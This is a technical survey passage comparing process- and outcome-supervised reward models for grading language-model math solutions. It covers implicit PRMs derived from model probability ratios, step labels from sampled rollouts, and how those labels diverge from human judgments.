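In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reached a less favorable conclusion about outcome labels, using the competition problems in MATH and verifiers fine-tuned from GPT-4. The PRM trained on PRM800K and the ORM on 100 sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM had. Each verifier chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the ORM 72.4%, while majority voting reached 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

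This comparison confounds the kind of supervision with the choice of training data, because the verifiers learned from different solutions. The PRM trained mostly on convincing but wrong solutions chosen to expose its mistakes, while the ORM trained on a random sample. A fair comparison required both kinds of label on the same solutions, and that many human step labels would have cost too much. The researchers therefore used the large PRM in place of human labelers and trained much smaller verifiers on its judgments.

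A small model wrote up to 200 solutions to each problem, and the researchers labeled every solution in three ways. The first method used the large PRM's verdict on each step up to the first mistake. The second also used the large PRM, but kept only a single verdict on the whole solution, which counted as correct if every step passed. The third checked the final answer. The three methods treat typical solutions as follows:

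| Solution | Large PRM, step by step | Large PRM, whole solution | Final-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | every step correct | correct | correct |
| Mistake at step 3, wrong answer | steps 1–2 correct, step 3 incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Mistake at step 3, right answer | steps 1–2 correct, step 3 incorrect | incorrect | correct |

The last row is a false positive, a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Only the final-answer check marks it as correct, which trains the verifier to score faulty reasoning highly. The two methods that use the large PRM mark the same solutions as incorrect and differ only in whether the verifier learns where the mistake is.

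Lightman and colleagues tested the small verifiers by having them choose among 500 solutions. Step-by-step labels gave the best results at every size of training set. Whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM came second, noticeably ahead of final-answer checks. False positives therefore explain only part of the ORM's disadvantage, since it still did worse when both verifiers learned from the same judge. The researchers thought the whole-solution verdicts were the fairer baseline for outcome supervision, because MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of false positives, but they left the choice to the reader.

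They attributed the rest of the gap to credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a solution caused it to fail. This is hardest on difficult problems, where most solutions fail, so learning that another one failed provides little information. If 90% of solutions to a problem are wrong, the label "wrong" provides about 0.15 bits. If the first mistake is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, identifying the step adds another 3.3 bits.

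Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the PRM was ahead in all five difficulty bands of the test. On the easiest problems, the large ORM did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew. A larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final-answer errors between an ORM and a PRM (14.8% and 14.1% wrong), which seems to contradict Lightman and colleagues' results. Lightman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the amount of human labeling. Uesato's team had outcome labels for several hundred thousand solutions but step labels for only 1,560, while PRM800K has step labels for 75,000. In the controlled experiment, a verifier trained on a few step-labeled solutions performed about as well as one trained on many outcome-labeled solutions, and with more step labels it performed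 better. This explanation seems plausible to me, although the teams also used different problems and models.

The results of Lightman and colleagues don't contradict the finding that an ORM's verdicts match human step labels. They trained their ORM to predict the outcome at every token, so it scored intermediate steps, but they used only the final score. They measured how often the chosen solution had the right final answer, and didn't compare the earlier scores with human labels or use the ORM to find the first mistake, as ProcessBench later did. An ORM could judge many steps correctly and still be worse than a PRM at picking one solution out of 1,860.

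Still, the 2023 result shaped what researchers expected of the two methods. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), called the process-supervised verifier "much more reliable" but noted that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. The survey *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats ORMs as poorly suited to judging intermediate steps, partly because a later mistake can hide that the earlier steps were sound. According to *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), researchers by then generally assumed that PRMs outperform ORMs, based mainly on evidence from mathematics and closely related subjects.

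## How does a ratio of two language models yield a reward for every step?

An implicit PRM is an ordinary language model, without the extra output layer that most verifiers use to produce a score. Its score for a solution depends on how much more probable the solution is under this model than under a second, fixed language model, called the reference model. Language models assign a probability to every token, so the score splits into one part per step, even if training used only outcome labels.

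The method grew out of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of responses, one better than the other. Suppose a developer wants a model that earns a high reward r without drifting far from a reference model, and a constant β sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible model under this objective gives a response y the probability

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z,

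where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [p*(y) ÷ p_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Two responses to the same prompt have the same Z, so Z cancels when we compare them. A developer can therefore use the log ratio as the reward and train the language model itself to give the better response a higher ratio.

This derivation treats a response as a single unit. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended it to single tokens. If a token turns the prefix s into the longer prefix s′, then for the best model

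β log [p*(token | s) ÷ p_ref(token | s)] = r(token) + V(s′) − V(s).

V is a "soft" value, computed by averaging exp(future reward/β) over the reference model's continuations, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β. The exponential gives high-reward continuations extra weight, so V is at least as high as the plain average of future reward. If the only reward comes at the end, as with a final-answer check, r(token) is zero at every earlier token, and the log ratio there is the change in V, which is progress measured with soft value instead of ordinary value.

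Their evidence that trained models behave this way was mostly a demonstration. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation and changed an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The token scores stood out at both changes and stayed about the same elsewhere. They called this a qualitative observation that needed a larger study.

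### Outcome labels instead of preferences

Yuan, Li and colleagues showed in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that the split into steps works with outcome labels too, and with almost any loss. They define the reward for a complete solution as

r(y) = β log [p(y) ÷ p_ref(y)],

where p is the model in training and p_ref is usually a frozen copy of it from before training. To learn from outcome labels, they treat σ(r(y)) as the predicted probability that the final answer is right, σ being the logistic function, and minimize the cross-entropy

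−l log σ(r(y)) − (1 − l) log [1 − σ(r(y))],

where l is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes solutions with right answers more probable relative to the reference model, and solutions with wrong answers less probable.

A language model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, so the log ratio of two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens. A step's reward is the sum over its own tokens, and q is the running total after that step. The loss contains no separate term for any step.

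Their first proposition gives the running total a meaning. It equals the exponential average of the final rewards,

q = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

with the average taken over the reference model's continuations of the prefix. The proof is short. By definition, exp(r(y)/β) is p(y) ÷ p_ref(y). For a solution that consists of the prefix and a continuation c, this is the prefix's ratio times p(c) ÷ p_ref(c). Averaging over the reference model's continuations means multiplying each term by p_ref(c) and adding them up. The p_ref(c) cancels, which leaves the prefix's ratio times the sum of all the p(c). That sum is 1, because the trained model's probabilities add up to 1. The average is therefore the prefix's ratio, and β times its logarithm is q.

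Suppose β = 1, the trained model makes a prefix 1.2 times as probable as the reference model does, and only two continuations are possible:

| Continuation | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio for the whole solution | Reward for the whole solution | Reward for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.92 | 0.652 | 0.470 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.48 | −0.734 | −0.916 |

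The two ratios, 1.92 and 0.48, average 1.2, which is the prefix's ratio. The running total after the prefix is log 1.2 = 0.182. This is the exponential average of the two rewards, and it lies between their plain average, −0.041, and the higher reward, 0.652.

The second proposition states that the running total, which equals the exponential average, always lies between the plain average and the maximum. The exponential average can't exceed the maximum, because no term in it is larger than exp(maximum/β). It can't be less than the plain average, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Yuan and colleagues add that it approaches the plain average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. That holds if the rewards stay fixed while β changes, but for a given pair of models every reward is β times a log ratio. Doubling β therefore doubles the plain average,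 the maximum and the running total, so the running total stays at the same relative position between the other two.

Yuan and colleagues argue from the second proposition that implicit PRMs may estimate value better than labels from sampled continuations. A hard label records whether any continuation from a step succeeds, which corresponds to the maximum and is too generous. A soft label records the share that succeed, which corresponds to the plain average and, they say, is too low on difficult problems because the model seldom finds a correct solution. The implicit PRM's exponential average lies between the two and might avoid both errors. But if value means the success rate of the model that writes the continuations, the soft label is an unbiased estimate and the exponential average is too high.

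### What the identity leaves open

The proof of the first proposition uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1, so the result holds for any two language models, even if one was trained on shuffled labels. The running total is always an exact average of the model's own final rewards, but training alone determines whether those rewards are related to correct answers.

Under the identity, the running total also starts at 0 however hard the problem, because both models give the empty text a probability of 1 and the log of their ratio is 0. The soft value of a true right-or-wrong reward would depend on difficulty. By the formula in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), with β = 1, it starts at 0.93 on a problem that the reference model solves 90% of the time and at 0.16 on one that it solves 10% of the time. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy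 RL* (2026) uses the corresponding result that the best model's log ratio equals the reward minus this starting value. A correct solution, which has a reward of 1, therefore scores 0.07 on the easier problem and 0.84 on the harder one.

The missing baseline makes no difference when a developer compares solutions to the same problem, but it matters if the developer wants to read the score as a probability. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time. The ratios of its solutions must average 1, so the ratios of the correct ones average at most 2, and their rewards average at most β log 2. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05, so this limit is 0.035, which gives a predicted probability of σ(0.035) = 0.51. However well training goes, a typical new correct solution from the reference model can't get a predicted probability much above one half. The scores can still rank solutions well,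 because the rewards of wrong solutions can fall far below zero.

### Choosing among finished solutions

To test implicit PRMs, Yuan and colleagues collected 33,000 mathematics problems and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write eight solutions to each. They trained the verifiers starting from this same model and also used it as the reference. They then used the verifiers for best-of-N on 500 problems from MATH, with solutions from three models and N values of 4, 16 and 64. Each solution's score was its lowest step reward. They compared the results with their own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations. The table gives the percentage of right answers at N = 64 and the average over all nine combinations of model and N.

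| Verifier | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Untrained reference model | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |

The version trained with DPO did best. The cross-entropy version beat Math-Shepherd by 0.6 points, or three problems in 500, which is too small a lead to mean much. Used alone, the cross-entropy version did worse than majority voting, but the two combined did better than either.

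The difference in computation is much clearer. Collecting the data and training the verifier took 38.8 times as much compute for Math-Shepherd as for the cross-entropy implicit PRM. The cross-entropy version also needed very little data. Even when trained on one solution per problem, it improved on a single attempt for all three models. Adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems, and adding chatbot or programming data didn't help.

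The untrained reference model's score is the hardest result for the theory to explain. Comparing this model with itself would make every ratio 1, so the researchers scored each step by its log-probability alone. This gained 6.7 points over a single attempt, compared with 11.3 for the DPO version. The rule favors solutions whose steps are all short and predictable, and such solutions are apparently more often right. The trained verifiers also worked about as well without the reference model, using log-probabilities alone. A large part of the success in this test therefore came from the probabilities the original Llama model already assigned, and only the rest from outcome labels.

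Yuan and colleagues also continued training the DPO version on step labels from their Math-Shepherd reimplementation, but the average of the nine results fell slightly, from 50.4 to 50.1. (The paper prints these averages as 49.3 and 49.2, which don't match the individual results.) The researchers warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because theirs were noisy and another way of training on them might have worked. The labels came from checking the final answers of continuations, so they contained no human judgments of the steps.

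### Different divisions of the same total

Training on whole solutions constrains only the total reward. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this leaves the rewards of individual steps "weakly identified", because there are many ways to divide the same total among the steps. A model could learn to assign reward to formatting, or to anything else that correlates with success, and still fit every outcome label.

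In the worked example, continuation A has a total reward of 0.652, of which 0.182 comes from the prefix and 0.470 from the last step. Suppose a second model gives the prefix a ratio of 0.98 and continuation A a probability of 0.98. The ratio for the whole solution is still 1.92, so the total reward is still 0.652. But the prefix now has a reward of −0.02 and the last step 0.673, so the first model rewards the prefix and the second slightly penalizes it. The models' total rewards differ only for continuation B, where the first gives −0.734 and the second −3.24. If B isn't in the training data, both models have the same loss.

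This is consistent with the first proposition. The running total is an average over every continuation the reference model could write, so correct rewards for all of them would determine the reward of every step. But training includes only eight solutions per problem, almost none of the possible continuations, so the average depends on whatever rewards the network assigns to the rest.

Rafailov and colleagues had described the same freedom in general terms. One can choose any quantity that depends on the prefix and add its change over each step to that step's reward. When the rewards are summed, these changes cancel except for the quantity's first and last values, so quite different step rewards can imply identical preferences between finished responses.

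*The Weakest Link Tells It All* makes a related objection. The total is a plain sum, so the gradient of the loss is the same with respect to every step's reward in a solution. If a solution fails because of an error at step 4, training lowers the rewards of steps 1 to 3 just as strongly. The rewards of the sound steps recover only if similar steps appear in solutions that succeed. The same is true of an ORM that scores every prefix, but its loss at least compares each prefix's score with the outcome.

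### Sensitivity to wording

A second weakness comes from using token probabilities as the score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same language models and were trained with the same data and loss.

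Their explanation is that raising the reward of one response in training affects other responses differently in the two kinds of model. In an explicit model, the rewards of responses with similar internal representations rise together, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. In an implicit model, the reward rises only if the response's particular tokens become more probable, which makes other tokens that could appear in the same place less probable. Raising the reward of "I agree" can therefore lower that of "Yes, that's right". The researchers prove that, in a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, an implicit model never does better than chance on tokens it wasn't trained on.

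They tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing responses, trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement, and then tested the models on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models got about 2% right, far worse than guessing, so training had mostly reversed their ranking of the paraphrases.

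With realistic data the results were more mixed. These are average accuracies, in percent, at picking the better of two responses, for six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chatbot preferences | paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chatbot preferences | mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
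| Mathematics solutions | same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics solutions | a different mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics solutions | chatbot responses and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row is the most worrying for grading mathematics, because an implicit model that was almost perfect on one set of solutions was close to chance on another. But when the models moved from chatbot data to mathematics and code, the implicit ones did better by 10 points. The researchers leave the reasons to future work.

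They also ruled out a more obvious explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. In one experiment, implicit models learned to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. They picked out the valid route 99.3% of the time on new networks but could not produce a single one. Yuan and colleagues had seen something similar. After training with DPO, their best verifier solved only 25.8% of MATH problems, down from 45.2% before training, and the only version that got better at solving problems was the worst verifier.

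Razin and colleagues scored only complete responses, but the reward for a step is a sum of the same token ratios, so step rewards are probably sensitive to wording too. This sensitivity may not always be harmful, since "36 + 5 = 41" and "36 + 5 = 42" differ by a single token and a verifier should score them differently. But it makes training on solutions in one style and grading solutions in another risky.

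### Training every prefix directly

Gao and colleagues keep the log ratio but compare its running total with the outcome label after every token instead of only at the end. They call the result an implicit prefix-value reward model. It applies the method Cobbe and colleagues used for their token-level verifier to a ratio of two language models. This removes much of the ambiguity in the worked example. The models that assigned ratios of 1.2 and 0.98 to the prefix had the same loss on continuation A, but their losses differ once the loss includes a term for the prefix. If most solutions that begin with the prefix succeed, the higher ratio fits better.

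A running total tends to grow with the length of the text, so the researchers divide it by the number of tokens so far, t, to get a score v(t). For a solution of T tokens with outcome label l, the loss is the average over all T positions of

−l log σ(v(t) − m) − (1 − l) log [1 − σ(v(t) + m)].

The margin m, set to 5, widens the gap between prefixes of successful and failed solutions. Because of this margin, and because the training data pairs one right solution with one wrong solution for each problem, σ(v(t)) is only a score for telling good prefixes from bad ones. It would estimate the probability of success if there were no margin and solutions were sampled in their natural proportions.

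On ProcessBench, they scored each step by its own log ratio. The table compares the resulting average F1 with that of Q-RM, an explicit token-level reward model trained on pairs of responses.

| Base model | Implicit PRM | Prefix-value model | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |

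Training every prefix helped all four models, by 13.7 points for the smallest and 3.4 for the largest. Larger models may divide credit sensibly among the steps without this training, in which case weak identification matters less in practice than in principle. Even the best result here is well below the 56.5 of the Qwen model trained on PRM800K. The gains were smaller on best-of-N, where the average rose from 25.1% to 28.1% for the smallest model and from 46.7% to 46.8% for the largest.

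Several things changed at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring every prefix. Removing the margin lowered the smallest model's F1 only to 37.0, so most of the gain came from either the loss at every prefix or the division by length. The training solutions also marked their steps with tags such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY, which ProcessBench solutions don't have. Gao and colleagues think the ordinary implicit PRMs had partly learned the format. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect less dependence on format rather than a better division of credit among steps.

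A further experiment suggests that the loss at early prefixes matters for finding errors. The smallest model's F1 was 40.1 when early prefixes had more weight and 37.2 when late prefixes did. Late weighting was better for best-of-N on MATH, with 46.5% compared with 43.1% for early weighting. This makes sense because best-of-N requires a good judgment of the finished solution, while locating an error requires good scores before the end.

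The change in score at a single token remains a poor predictor of success. Gao and colleagues cut solutions off at random points, took the five most probable next tokens at each, and let the model continue once from each of the 2,500 resulting prefixes. The prefix's score predicted success moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The change in score from the new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. One token rarely decides the outcome and one continuation is a noisy measure of value, so even perfect scores would give a low correlation. Still, the value networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined were similarly poor at comparing next steps.

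The prefix-value model's score also starts from zero on every problem. When Gao and colleagues retrain the model during reinforcement learning, they correct for this by adding a term for difficulty, the log odds of the language model's current success rate on the problem. If the language model solves a problem 90% of the time, they add log(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.2, to the score of every prefix. It is especially useful here that outcome labels are easy to obtain, because the verifier has to be updated as the language model changes. The same is true in PRIME, a method that trains language models on rewards from an implicit PRM.

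Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are wrong if read as judgments of correctness. When a solution recovers from an early mistake and reaches the right answer, training marks every prefix after the mistake as good.

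## How are step labels made by sampling continuations?

Most prefixes in a verifier's training data have only one ending, so their outcome labels are very noisy estimates of value. A developer can get a better estimate by sampling more endings from the same prefix and counting the correct ones. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this method to label steps without human graders. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they label a solution as follows:

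1. Cut the solution after a step and keep the prefix.
2. Have a language model, called the completer, continue from the prefix to a final answer N times. Each continuation is a rollout.
3. Compare each rollout's final answer with the known answer.
4. Give the step a hard label (1 if any rollout is correct, otherwise 0) or a soft label (the share of rollouts that are correct).
5. Repeat this for the other steps, then train a PRM to predict the labels.

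For the pens solution, where the values after the three steps were 0.95, 0.10 and 0, a typical result with N = 8 would be:

| Cut after | Correct rollouts | Hard label | Soft label | Human step label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (3 boxes make 36) | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| Step 2 (36 + 5 = 42) | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 | incorrect |
| Step 3 (the answer is 42) | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | incorrect |

One rollout corrected the sum, so the hard labels put the first error at step 3 instead of step 2.

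The only human input is the answer key. A program checks every rollout against it, so the key used to label finished solutions can also be used to label each step. The method takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 continuations. The Math-Shepherd team labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, using a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts per step. They trained their PRM on hard labels because an ordinary language model can learn these by predicting one of two special tokens after each step. They used the PRM to choose among solutions and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

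### Sampling error with eight rollouts

Suppose a prefix is correct but the problem is hard, and the completer succeeds from there with probability 0.2. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, and the hard label then marks a good step as bad. Now suppose a prefix contains an error, and the completer repairs it with probability 0.1. At least one of the eight rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and the hard label then marks a bad step as good.

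More rollouts reduce one error and increase the other:

| Rollouts per step | Correct prefix marked bad | Wrong prefix marked good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 41% | 34% |
| 8 | 17% | 57% |
| 16 | 3% | 81% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 97% |

A stronger completer has the same effect as more rollouts. If it succeeds from the correct prefix with probability 0.4 and from the wrong one with probability 0.25, eight rollouts mislabel the correct prefix as bad 2% of the time and the wrong prefix as good 90% of the time. For a weaker completer, with success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.03, these error rates are 43% and 22%.

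The number of successes contains information that the hard label discards. With the original success probabilities of 0.2 from the correct prefix and 0.1 from the wrong one, exactly one success in eight continuations is slightly more likely from the wrong prefix (38%) than from the correct one (34%), while three successes are over four times as likely from the correct one. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives more generally that positive labels are least reliable when they depend on few successful continuations.

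Soft labels keep this information, but they are noisy at N = 8. In the same example, the wrong prefix gets a higher soft label than the correct one 17% of the time, and the two tie another 25% of the time. More rollouts do solve this problem, because the soft labels settle at 0.2 and 0.1. But a developer who wants to know which prefix contains an error still needs a cut-off between these values. On an easier problem, a wrong prefix might have a value of 0.5, so no single cut-off works for every problem.

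### How often the labels match human judgments

The Math-Shepherd team labeled 160 steps from the GSM8K training set by hand and compared them with hard labels from rollouts. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 completer and N = 4, the rollout labels matched the hand labels on 86% of steps. Accuracy fell as N rose above 4, which the researchers attributed to wrong steps being marked as good. This fits the calculation above, since a strong completer seldom fails from a correct prefix on grade-school problems, and additional rollouts mostly add chances to reach the right answer by luck after a wrong step.

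The sample of 160 steps is small, so the margin of error is about 5 points even if the steps are independent. The 86% is also less impressive if most of the steps were sound, because a method that approved every step would then score well too. Earlier automatic methods, which compared steps with reference solutions, reached 61% to 76% on the same task.

A 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85.0% with N = 4, one or two steps fewer out of 160. Smaller completers did worse on a finer measure, the cross-entropy between the rollout labels and the human labels. The 70-billion-parameter completer's labels also became much worse when the researchers removed the questions behind the 160 steps from its training set. They concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. The completer that reached 86% had trained on an expanded version of the GSM8K training set, so its accuracy on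 unfamiliar problems could be lower.

Results on competition mathematics vary widely. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with human labels from PRM800K. Agreement was between 61% and 67%, and the two largest completers agreed with the human labels less often than the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics models did. We would expect this if stronger completers also make more repairs.

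Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, found higher agreement on PRM800K, again with eight rollouts. Agreement was 78.2% for a weak completer and 83.4% for a strong one, but they used only 50 problems. The mix of steps could explain much of the difference from Xie and colleagues' results. In PRM800K, 73% of all steps are correct, so a labeler that approved every step in a random sample would score about 73%.

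In an example of a repair from *Athena*, the task is to find two perfect squares that differ by 133 and have the smallest possible sum. The given steps wrongly factor 133 as 13 × 10. The weak completer continues with these factors and gets a fraction. The strong completer rejects them because they don't give whole numbers, tries 19 × 7, and reaches the correct answer, 205. Its success would give the wrong factorization a hard label of 1.

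To address this, the researchers keep only the steps on which the weak and strong completers agree. A step is probably bad if the strong completer fails and probably good if the weak one succeeds. Agreement with human labels rose to 94.1% on the remaining steps, although this filter also removes many of the hardest steps to label. Other teams keep a step only if its rollout label matches the label from a language model that judges the step directly. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) applies this filter to steps in writing software tests and keeps only 69,400 of 165,700 labels.

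### Training on the percentage

Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, independently developed nearly the same procedure, which they call model-induced process supervision (MiPS). They trained their verifier on soft labels, using 32 rollouts per step for GSM8K and eight for MATH. They also applied the method to short Python programs, running tests instead of checking an answer.

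Soft labels tend to be too low and hard labels too high, so the best way to combine step scores when choosing among solutions depends on the label type. In a GSM8K test with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a verifier trained on soft labels chose a correct solution 80.3% of the time when it ranked solutions by their highest step score and 77.8% when it used the lowest. With hard labels, the lowest score worked better, at 79.2% compared with 78.1% for the highest.

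They also found that including scores from the earliest steps often made selection worse. They attribute this to poor rollout estimates for early steps. A rollout from an early prefix has to complete most of the solution, so its result depends heavily on what the completer does later.

Findings differ on whether hard or soft labels train the better PRM. Math-Shepherd found no substantial difference. Zhang and colleagues also found no difference on unfiltered data, where both labels gave an average ProcessBench F1 of 40.2. But when they removed solutions on which rollouts and a language-model judge disagreed about the first error, hard labels were clearly better. This is probably because the filter removes many false hard labels, while a soft label on a correct step is still low if the problem is difficult.

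A developer can also train on the count itself. One success in eight continuations gives a soft label of 0.125, but the same count is quite likely if the true value is 0.05 or 0.3. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* therefore trains a PRM to output a Beta distribution over possible values, with a mean and a concentration that measures how certain the estimate is. The loss is the negative log-probability of the observed count under that distribution, so the model doesn't have to match a noisy percentage exactly. On mathematics problems with images, this improved best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model. Some of the gain may come from the rule for choosing solutions, which also penalized uncertain steps.

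### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Labeling every step is wasteful if a developer needs to know only where the first error is. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds that error by binary search. It samples k rollouts from the middle of a failed solution. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, OmegaPRM assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this until one step remains.

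With binary search, the number of rollouts for a solution with M steps grows as k log M instead of kM. For 16 steps and k = 8, the search needs four checks and 32 rollouts, while labeling every step needs 128. OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and searches them for errors in turn, favoring those that failed from a prefix with a high success rate, because they contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same computation, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 by the step-by-step method, a 75-fold gain. Binary search alone saves a factor of about four on a 16-step solution, so most of the gain must come from reusing rollouts.

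Binary search reliably finds the first wrong step only if every check gives the correct result. Suppose an eight-step solution first goes wrong at step 3, and each check samples eight rollouts. Suppose also that correct prefixes always yield at least one success, and that each rollout from a wrong prefix has a 0.1 chance of reaching the right answer. Checking the steps in order finds the error if all eight rollouts from step 3 fail, which happens 43% of the time. Binary search checks step 4 first and step 3 later, so it finds the error only if all sixteen rollouts fail, which happens 19% of the time. If any rollout from step 4 succeeds, the search moves on to the later steps and misses the error.

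Luo and colleagues reduced such errors by running 32 attempts at each problem and discarding the problems that the model always or never solved. Training on soft labels then gave 70.1% accuracy in classifying steps on a small test set, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Taking a majority vote among a Gemini model's 64 solutions to each MATH problem gave 67.2% accuracy. Weighting the votes with their PRM raised this to 69.4%, while a PRM trained on PRM800K raised it to 67.6%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs an answer key, so it can't be used for open-ended tasks.

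### Correcting for the completer's ability

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran eight rollouts per step on the ProcessBench solutions and compared the first step from which every rollout failed with the first error humans marked. On problems the completer seldom solved, the rollout labels tended to place the error too early. For a capable Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved. These are the two sampling errors from the N = 8 calculation.

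They then changed both the data and the labels. They kept problems that the completer usually solved, accepted solutions with correct answers as sound without any rollouts, and spent the rollouts on failed solutions. They gave a hard label of 1 to steps well before the estimated first error. For the two steps just before it, where the real error often lies, they used

min(share of correct rollouts after the step ÷ the completer's success rate on the problem, 1).

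Dividing a step's soft label by the completer's success rate on the problem makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable. If the completer solves the problem 80% of the time, a soft label of 0.8 becomes 1 and a soft label of 0.2 becomes 0.25. *GenPRM* (2025) uses a similar ratio but divides by the soft label of the previous prefix, because many steps with some successful rollouts turned out to be wrong.

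In Ding and colleagues' test on ProcessBench, these changes cut the share of noisy labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for a Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% for a Qwen one. Some of this improvement presumably comes from dropping difficult problems. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 101,000 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter completer had an average F1 of 56.8. Adding samples from two larger completers raised it to 59.1, above the 56.5 of the Qwen model trained on PRM800K. Ding and colleagues measure the improvement from 19.9, the base model's score when prompted to act as a judge. Zhang and colleagues' 40.2 for training on raw rollout labels is a fairer baseline.

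The average hides a large difference between easy and hard problems:

| ProcessBench subset | F1, SCAN | F1, PRM800K | Sound solutions passed, SCAN (%) | Sound solutions passed, PRM800K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.9 | 68.2 | 90.7 | 95.3 |
| MATH | 65.3 | 62.6 | 73.6 | 90.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.9 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 87.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 44.2 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 86.3 |

SCAN's lead comes from the easier subsets. On olympiad problems, its PRM rejects about half of the sound solutions. We would expect this from a model that has partly learned value, because sound work on a hard problem often ends in failure.

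To handle repairs, Xie and colleagues use a second language model to check whether each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the pens example, the one successful rollout after "36 + 5 = 42" would no longer count, and the hard label would change from 1 to 0. The check raised agreement with the human labels in PRM800K from 61–67% to 67–71%. It can't correct the label when every rollout from a correct step fails, so the researchers also retrained the PRM several times, replacing labels that differed sharply from the PRM's own scores. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 with the repair check and 57.4 with retraining.

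## Where do the induced scores depart from human judgments?

Training on final answers, directly or through rollouts, pushes a step score towards value, while human graders mark correctness. Value and correctness come apart in five recurring situations:

| Situation | Example | Human label | Score that tracks value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step, but the completer can't finish the problem | a sound opening to an olympiad solution, after which every rollout fails | correct | low |
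| Wrong step that the model later repairs | "16 + 13 = 31", soon replaced by 16 + 29 = 45 | incorrect | high |
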